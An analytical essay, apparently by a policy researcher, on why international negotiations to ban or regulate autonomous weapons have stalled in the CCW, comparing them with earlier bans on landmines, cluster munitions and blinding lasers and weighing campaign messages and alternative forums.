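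The deadlock therefore depends on both the consensus rule and the military value of autonomous weapons. The rule would matter little if the major powers did not want these weapons, and under majority voting those powers could refuse to join a treaty but could not prevent one.

The rule also doesn't explain why supporters have stayed in the CCW for so long. When Norway moved talks on cluster munitions out of the CCW in 2006, only 25 states had supported a Swedish-led declaration on the subject at the Review Conference, and the organisers worried that too few governments would come to Oslo. The campaign against autonomous weapons now counts almost four times as many supporters, yet they are still pushing for a treaty inside the CCW.

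Supporters of a ban may have stayed in these talks because a separate treaty among willing states would achieve less this time. Many countries with landmines joined the 1997 treaty, so it could help people there even without the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out the United States and Russia would not bind two of the armies most likely to use them.

### Is autonomy too hard to define?

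Horowitz and Macdonald point out that governments agreed to ban landmines first and worked out a definition afterwards. They thought this order would not work for autonomous weapons, because the category is so broad that no government would know what it was giving up. Some guided missiles, for example, arguably select their own targets after launch. Asking for "meaningful human control" instead doesn't solve the problem, because governments would still have to agree on what "meaningful" means.

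Negotiators have faced similar difficulties before. The same laser could measure a distance or blind someone. In Vienna, the Americans wanted to ban lasers "specifically" designed to blind, and explained that this would include weapons with other functions. France took the word to mean "exclusively", while Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American explanation into the text.

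Negotiators who want a treaty can evidently accept an imperfect definition. Those working on the ban on blinding lasers had to define blindness, and the American and Austrian proposals used a standard eye test, which measures how blurred a person's sight is. John Marshall, a specialist on laser injuries, told delegates that this test was irrelevant because a laser destroys parts of the retina. The negotiators knew the test was unsuitable but kept it, along with a description in words, because it was the only internationally recognised measure. On cluster munitions, governments argued for more than a year and ended up with a definition that depends partly on the number and weight of the bomblets.

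The Group of Governmental Experts adopted a description of autonomous weapons by consensus in September 2026, but two months later Russia and the United States still opposed a mandate for a treaty. This is good evidence that the definition was not the main obstacle, though it is not conclusive, because governments might fight much harder over the same words in a treaty.

The breadth of the category could also make military value a bigger obstacle to a treaty. A government knows what it is losing when it gives up blinding lasers, but before accepting limits on autonomy it has to consider aircraft, submarines, air defences and weapons that nobody has invented yet. It may object to the whole treaty because of one of them.

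### How much did victims matter?

According to Horowitz and Macdonald, pictures and casualty figures helped shame governments into acting on landmines. This evidence also supported the legal case by showing that mines injured civilians in large numbers. In 2017, campaigners against autonomous weapons could offer only predictions, and an opponent could answer by predicting that the weapons would save lives.

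The laser ban shows that governments can act without many victims, but it was an easier case than autonomous weapons. People know what blindness is, and the ICRC could illustrate it with soldiers from another war. A death caused by an autonomous weapon looks like any other death in war, so a picture from the past would not show what is new about it. The laser ban also covered only one type of weapon.

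Victims were not enough to get a ban through the CCW either. Survivors spoke to the delegates, but the CCW banned neither landmines nor cluster munitions. Both weapons had many victims by the time willing governments wrote treaties outside the CCW, so victims may matter more for starting that kind of treaty. A government needs a good reason to host an expensive conference that its allies oppose, and thousands of injured civilians are a better reason than a forecast of harm. With only two cases, though, this is little more than a guess.

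### Have recent wars changed this?

Campaigners can no longer be told that autonomous weapons have never hurt anyone. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that more than 100 countries pushed for a binding agreement and cited AI-powered weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But "AI-powered" also covers systems that leave the choice of target to a person. To blame a particular death on autonomy, investigators have to establish several things:

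1. The weapon was able to select a target itself.
2. This function was switched on during the attack.
3. The software chose the target, and nobody had picked it beforehand.
4. A human operator would probably have acted differently.

The evidence from the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia is fairly good on the first two points. It is weaker on the third, because an operator had apparently sent the drone to a petrol station and left the software to find a target there. There is very little evidence on the fourth, since a pilot could also have attacked the petrol station or hit the same wall on the way.

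Landmines and cluster munitions left injuries or duds that identified them, and a laser leaves a burn on the retina that an eye specialist can examine. A hospital in Ukraine can count its drone victims, but it can't tell whether a person or a computer was steering each drone. Campaigners therefore have a few reported incidents to cite, but no casualty total for autonomous weapons.

A passer-by's video of a drone diving at a building would look the same whether the drone was piloted or autonomous. A piloted drone has to send pictures back to its pilot, and armies can publish them afterwards, but a drone that transmits nothing leaves no such recording unless someone recovers its memory. Most of the frightening footage from Ukraine probably shows piloted drones.

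Three months after newspapers reported the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, governments in Geneva failed to agree on negotiations. That is too soon to judge whether such deaths can influence the talks, and Russia, whose drone it was, was the government least likely to change its position. More victims may bring a treaty more supporters, but armies also learn from the same attacks that the weapons work. Landmine victims became famous when most armies were losing interest in mines, while the first reported deaths from autonomous drones have come as armies are learning how useful these drones can be.

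## Would a different message or forum produce a treaty?

A different message could win a treaty more supporters, but it probably wouldn't persuade Russia or the United States. Moving the talks to another forum could produce a treaty without them, and enough governments already seem willing to start negotiating. It is less clear how much such a treaty would achieve. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions led many countries to destroy their weapons, but several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from these treaties since 2025.

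### Arguing from human dignity

Campaigners at first opposed autonomous weapons mainly because they thought machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article by Rosert and Sauer, raises the same concern, since whether someone counts as a civilian depends heavily on the situation and is hard to express in code. But it advises campaigners to rely on the argument less, because engineers might solve the problem.

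They also dislike what the argument implies about soldiers. If autonomous weapons are wrong only because they endanger civilians, armies may use them freely against combatants. Governments could then agree to keep the weapons away from civilians, for example by using them only on the high seas, and consider the matter settled.

Rosert and Sauer would rather start from human dignity, which Germany's constitution protects by forbidding the state to treat people as objects. In their view, an autonomous weapon treats its victim as an object because its software matches data and fires without anyone having recognised a human being and decided to kill them. This holds even when the victim is a soldier and the software has made no mistake. Better targeting would therefore defeat the argument about civilians but not the one about dignity.

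Christof Heyns had already made this point about dignity in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, and campaigners and the ICRC had used it too. Rosert and Sauer complained that it kept getting lost among the legal arguments. When the GGE listed ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, five concerned the law and none mentioned dignity.

Critics object that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer answer that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on both. Their reply is fair, although military lawyers have had a long time to work out how those terms apply to real attacks.

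Others say that it makes no difference to the person killed whether a human or a machine made the decision. Rosert and Sauer think it matters to the victim, because a death that nobody decided on is arbitrary, and even more to the society that does the killing. They fear that the society will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed someone. They do not test this prediction about how people will behave.

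Existing weapons pose a harder problem for the dignity argument. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may never see the people it kills. If the crew's decision to fire is enough to respect those people's dignity, a commander can say the same about the decision to switch on an autonomous weapon. Governments could also give this reply to *Immoral Code*. And if the machine would kill fewer civilians, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

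Rosert and Sauer expect the dignity argument to appeal to the public, whose dislike of these weapons they describe as mostly visceral. The polling evidence is mixed. Most opponents in the Ipsos polls objected on moral grounds, but in the Prague researchers' experiment a small advantage in accuracy won many Americans over to the weapons. The dignity argument may be better at keeping committed opponents than at winning new ones.

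The dignity argument also fits the CCW poorly, because the convention deals with the laws of war, where dignity is a less important concept. Rosert and Sauer accept this, but reply that dignity matters more in the General Assembly and that the talks might move out of the CCW anyway.

### Requiring human control

Campaigners could also ask governments to keep people in control of force, rather than to ban a type of weapon. Sauer concedes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the two requests may amount to the same thing, but he thinks the wording affects what negotiators have to do. Older arms control treaties relied on defining and counting equipment. That won't work for autonomy, a function that an inspector can't see from the outside, especially when parts of the system may be in different places.

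A duty of human control would apply to the attack instead of the equipment. In any attack, a person or a machine has to find the target, fix its position, track it, select it and engage it. A drone that navigates by itself already does part of the finding, and few people object. The duty would mostly cover selecting and engaging the target.

This approach would also still apply as software improves, since an army would have to keep people in control however accurate its weapons became. It would require less of governments than a ban, because they could keep an aircraft or a gun and change how they use it.

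But it doesn't make cheating easier to detect. An inspector who can't tell whether a weapon is autonomous could determine whether somebody controlled it only from records kept by the army that used it. An army could also meet a weak requirement with the kind of nominal approval that campaigners have criticised in Gaza.

Governments accepted part of this message when they approved the GGE's report in September 2026. Two months later, Russia and the United States still blocked treaty negotiations. Both countries can evidently accept a lot of language about human control as long as it isn't binding, so better language is unlikely to persuade them to negotiate a treaty.

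Sauer offers another argument that might interest them more, because it gives a military power a selfish reason to want limits. Trading algorithms sometimes react to one another in ways nobody intended and cause sudden market crashes, and he worries that autonomous weapons could start a war in a similar way. He cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve. In one case, the systems responded to an unexpected situation with force that the players had not wanted to use. A war game is weak evidence about real wars, and a general could conclude merely that armies should switch off autonomous modes during a crisis.

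### What could each message put on film?

A film about harm to civilians could show the accident Human Rights Watch described to Russell, in which a robot shoots a child who is holding a toy gun. Audiences would understand it immediately, but it would invite the usual reply that better software could prevent such accidents.

A film about dignity would have to show a weapon that works perfectly, so that viewers couldn't blame a malfunction. It could follow an enemy soldier through an ordinary day until a drone kills him, then show an officer on the side that launched it learning of the death hours later from a number in a report. But the audience would have to care about an enemy soldier, and might feel just as sad if a human pilot had killed him. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are accurate, but the film doesn't make the dignity argument clearly because viewers can blame the murderers who launched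 them.

A documentary supporting human control could tell the true story of Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in 1983 when a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then several more. He correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Sauer says Petrov relied on a gut feeling, doubts about whether a real attack would look like that, and his experience that the system was not fully trustworthy. The story shows what a person can add, but it involves a warning system, not an autonomous weapon. And because the machine made a mistake, an official could again answer that later machines will be better.

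Nobody seems to have tested films like these against one another. The experiment proposed earlier for *Slaughterbots* could compare them by adding a few more groups of viewers.

### What do campaigners now recommend?

In May 2026 Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, a guide for people who campaign against inhumane weapons. Bonnie Docherty and a student, Victoria Yusupov, interviewed 14 campaigners. Three worked for Stop Killer Robots and none for the Future of Life Institute. The guide is a good record of what experienced campaigners think, but it doesn't test whether their methods work.

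Its advice on messages is to give people reasons for hope, such as the more than 55 million stockpiled mines that 94 countries have destroyed under the Mine Ban Treaty. It also recommends that when talks go badly, campaigners explain that particular governments or the voting rules are responsible, so that people don't conclude the whole idea has failed. Little of this advice concerns dignity or killer robots. It is reasonable advice for keeping volunteers and donors, but it gives a reluctant government no new reason to agree.

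The guide also suggests appealing to national interests. Campaigners could remind Canada and Norway that they led the earlier bans, or tell a government that a ban keeps a weapon out of its enemies' hands. Poland, for example, would have good reason to doubt the second argument, because a ban only restrains an enemy that joins and complies, and Russia is refusing even to negotiate.

The advice about whom to address is more convincing. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International) wants campaigners to speak less in Geneva and more in "Nairobi and Brussels and DC". Diplomats follow instructions, so it makes sense to lobby the people who write those instructions. The guide adds that local groups are likely to be more persuasive than foreigners, who may not understand the country's security problems. It offers no special plan for Moscow, but it suggests approaching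 opponents selectively to look for points of agreement.

Its suggestions on tools are mostly cheap:

- Campaigners should use TikTok and Instagram as well as newspapers and television.
- They should put legal and technical ideas into plain language.
- Researchers should keep documenting harm, including harm from new technology, and publish short summaries alongside their long reports.
- Campaigns could survey the public and track which politicians support a ban, as the campaign against nuclear weapons began doing in March 2026.

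The guide does not call for another *Slaughterbots*. It mentions video mainly as social media content and as a way for survivors to send recorded messages to meetings they can't attend. Lack of money is part of the reason they can't attend. The guide cites a fall of more than 30 per cent in funding for humanitarian organisations between 2024 and 2025, and Taslidžan says cuts have stopped her organisation from bringing survivors to conferences. Stricter visa rules have also made it harder for survivors to reach the UN in New York.

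The advice on research has the best evidence, because the study of M85 duds in Lebanon demonstrably affected the talks on cluster munitions. For a comparable study of autonomous weapons, researchers would have to recover the computers from many drones and establish how each one had selected its target.

### Stay in the CCW or leave?

Supporters have four main options, and they could try more than one.

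| Forum | Who could block a treaty | What supporters would need |
|---|---|---|
| CCW by consensus | Any member | Agreement from Russia and the United States |
| CCW by majority vote | A large enough minority | Members willing to break with the usual practice |
| UN General Assembly | A large enough minority | A resolution that starts negotiations |
| Separate treaty | No outside government | A host country and money |

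Staying in the CCW keeps the major powers in the talks and makes them more likely to join any protocol, though the text would probably be weaker. Until November 2026, most supporters accepted that trade-off. In 2025, Brazil's group of 42 countries said it was ready to negotiate "within the CCW" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Even the seven countries with the most ambitious plan for the Review Conference wanted a CCW protocol. Their proposal named no specific prohibitions (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

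The conference's failure to agree on negotiations has made some people less patient. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to act elsewhere. Paul Hannon, who used to run Mines Action Canada, wrote in a comment under the article that a treaty could still be reached, but not through the CCW. Both want a treaty, and governments may take longer to reach the same conclusion.

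Supporters of a treaty could challenge the convention's consensus practice without moving the talks elsewhere, and Rosert has argued that a majority could legally do so. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporters make up 77 per cent of the convention's 128 members, more than two thirds. A vote wouldn't force a treaty on anyone, because members join each protocol separately. But some of the 98 probably like having a veto on other subjects, and Russia might respond by obstructing the convention's other work. Russia has already blocked discussion of the protocol on incendiary weapons, according to the International Human Rights Clinic, so supporters may have less to lose than they think.

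No country has a veto in the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote less than a week later. The Assembly also set up the conference that negotiated the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could more easily cover police forces as well as armies, and campaigners could make more use of human rights law and the argument from dignity.

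So far, though, the Assembly has mostly sent the subject back to the CCW in Geneva. It held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, but opposition from some states prevented a second round in 2026. In December 2025 the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for that year's resolution, which left the work with the CCW. Many governments that vote for such a resolution might hesitate to start a rival process.

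Charli Carpenter argued for a separate treaty in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, after the Review Conference of December 2021 had agreed on little. She wrote that the campaigners' years in the CCW had been useful because they had met diplomats and recruited friendly governments there, and that they had probably never expected to persuade the countries with a veto. She thought the CCW's failure gave the campaigners' allies a good reason to leave, as they had done after one failed conference on landmines and another on cluster munitions.

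Carpenter predicted that governments would next meet about a treaty somewhere other than Geneva, but they kept meeting there for almost five more years. She also recognized that the effort lacked a government that cared enough to host the negotiations and could afford to, and she suggested New Zealand, Austria or Germany. Austria has since hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons, and both Austria and New Zealand were among the seven countries that pressed for quick negotiations in 2026. None of the three appears to have offered to host a separate process yet.

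### Does a ban matter if the major powers stay out?

Carpenter thinks such a treaty can change the behaviour of countries that never join it. A ban makes a weapon disreputable, so a government that uses it has to explain itself to its allies and its own citizens. She says this happened with landmines and cluster munitions, and suggests that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons strengthened the taboo on them. As possible evidence, she mentions a joint statement in which the five main nuclear powers said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already said the same thing in 1985.

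A sceptic would reply that these treaties bind only governments that don't expect to use the weapon, because governments that want it don't join and members that start to want it withdraw.

Recent events partly support the sceptic. Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. By November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) was reporting that Europe was planning anti-personnel mines again.

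Under Article 20 of the treaty, a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. So in July 2025 Ukraine instead "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this. Ukraine is therefore probably still legally bound by the ban.

Nor did the stigma restrain Russia, which never joined. Mines and other unexploded weapons may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory.

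The sceptic's account leaves out some evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced its members. They destroyed tens of millions of mines, including some that their armies might otherwise have kept for years. The five countries that left stayed in the treaty for about three years after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments don't usually announce or defend their departures from rules they consider meaningless, but these five gave formal notice and defended their decisions in public, and Ukraine announced a suspension when it could have laid mines and said nothing.

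Casualty figures don't settle the argument. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and similar devices killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the high total mainly to Myanmar and Syria, which suggests that the withdrawals were not the main cause. The total is far below the 26,000 a year that campaigners cited in the 1990s, but that number was an estimate, so the difference doesn't show how many lives the treaty saved. Clearance has continued despite the withdrawals. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) says deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

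A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less lasting effect on its members' armies than the landmine treaty. A country that leaves the landmine treaty after destroying its mines has to buy or make new ones, while a country that had only removed autonomous targeting from its drones might restore it with a software update. Members could agree not to sell such software or help others develop it, but that wouldn't stop companies in the United States or Russia.

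Fear of Russia doesn't always lead a government to oppose new rules. Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty but still joined Brazil's 2025 statement in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons.
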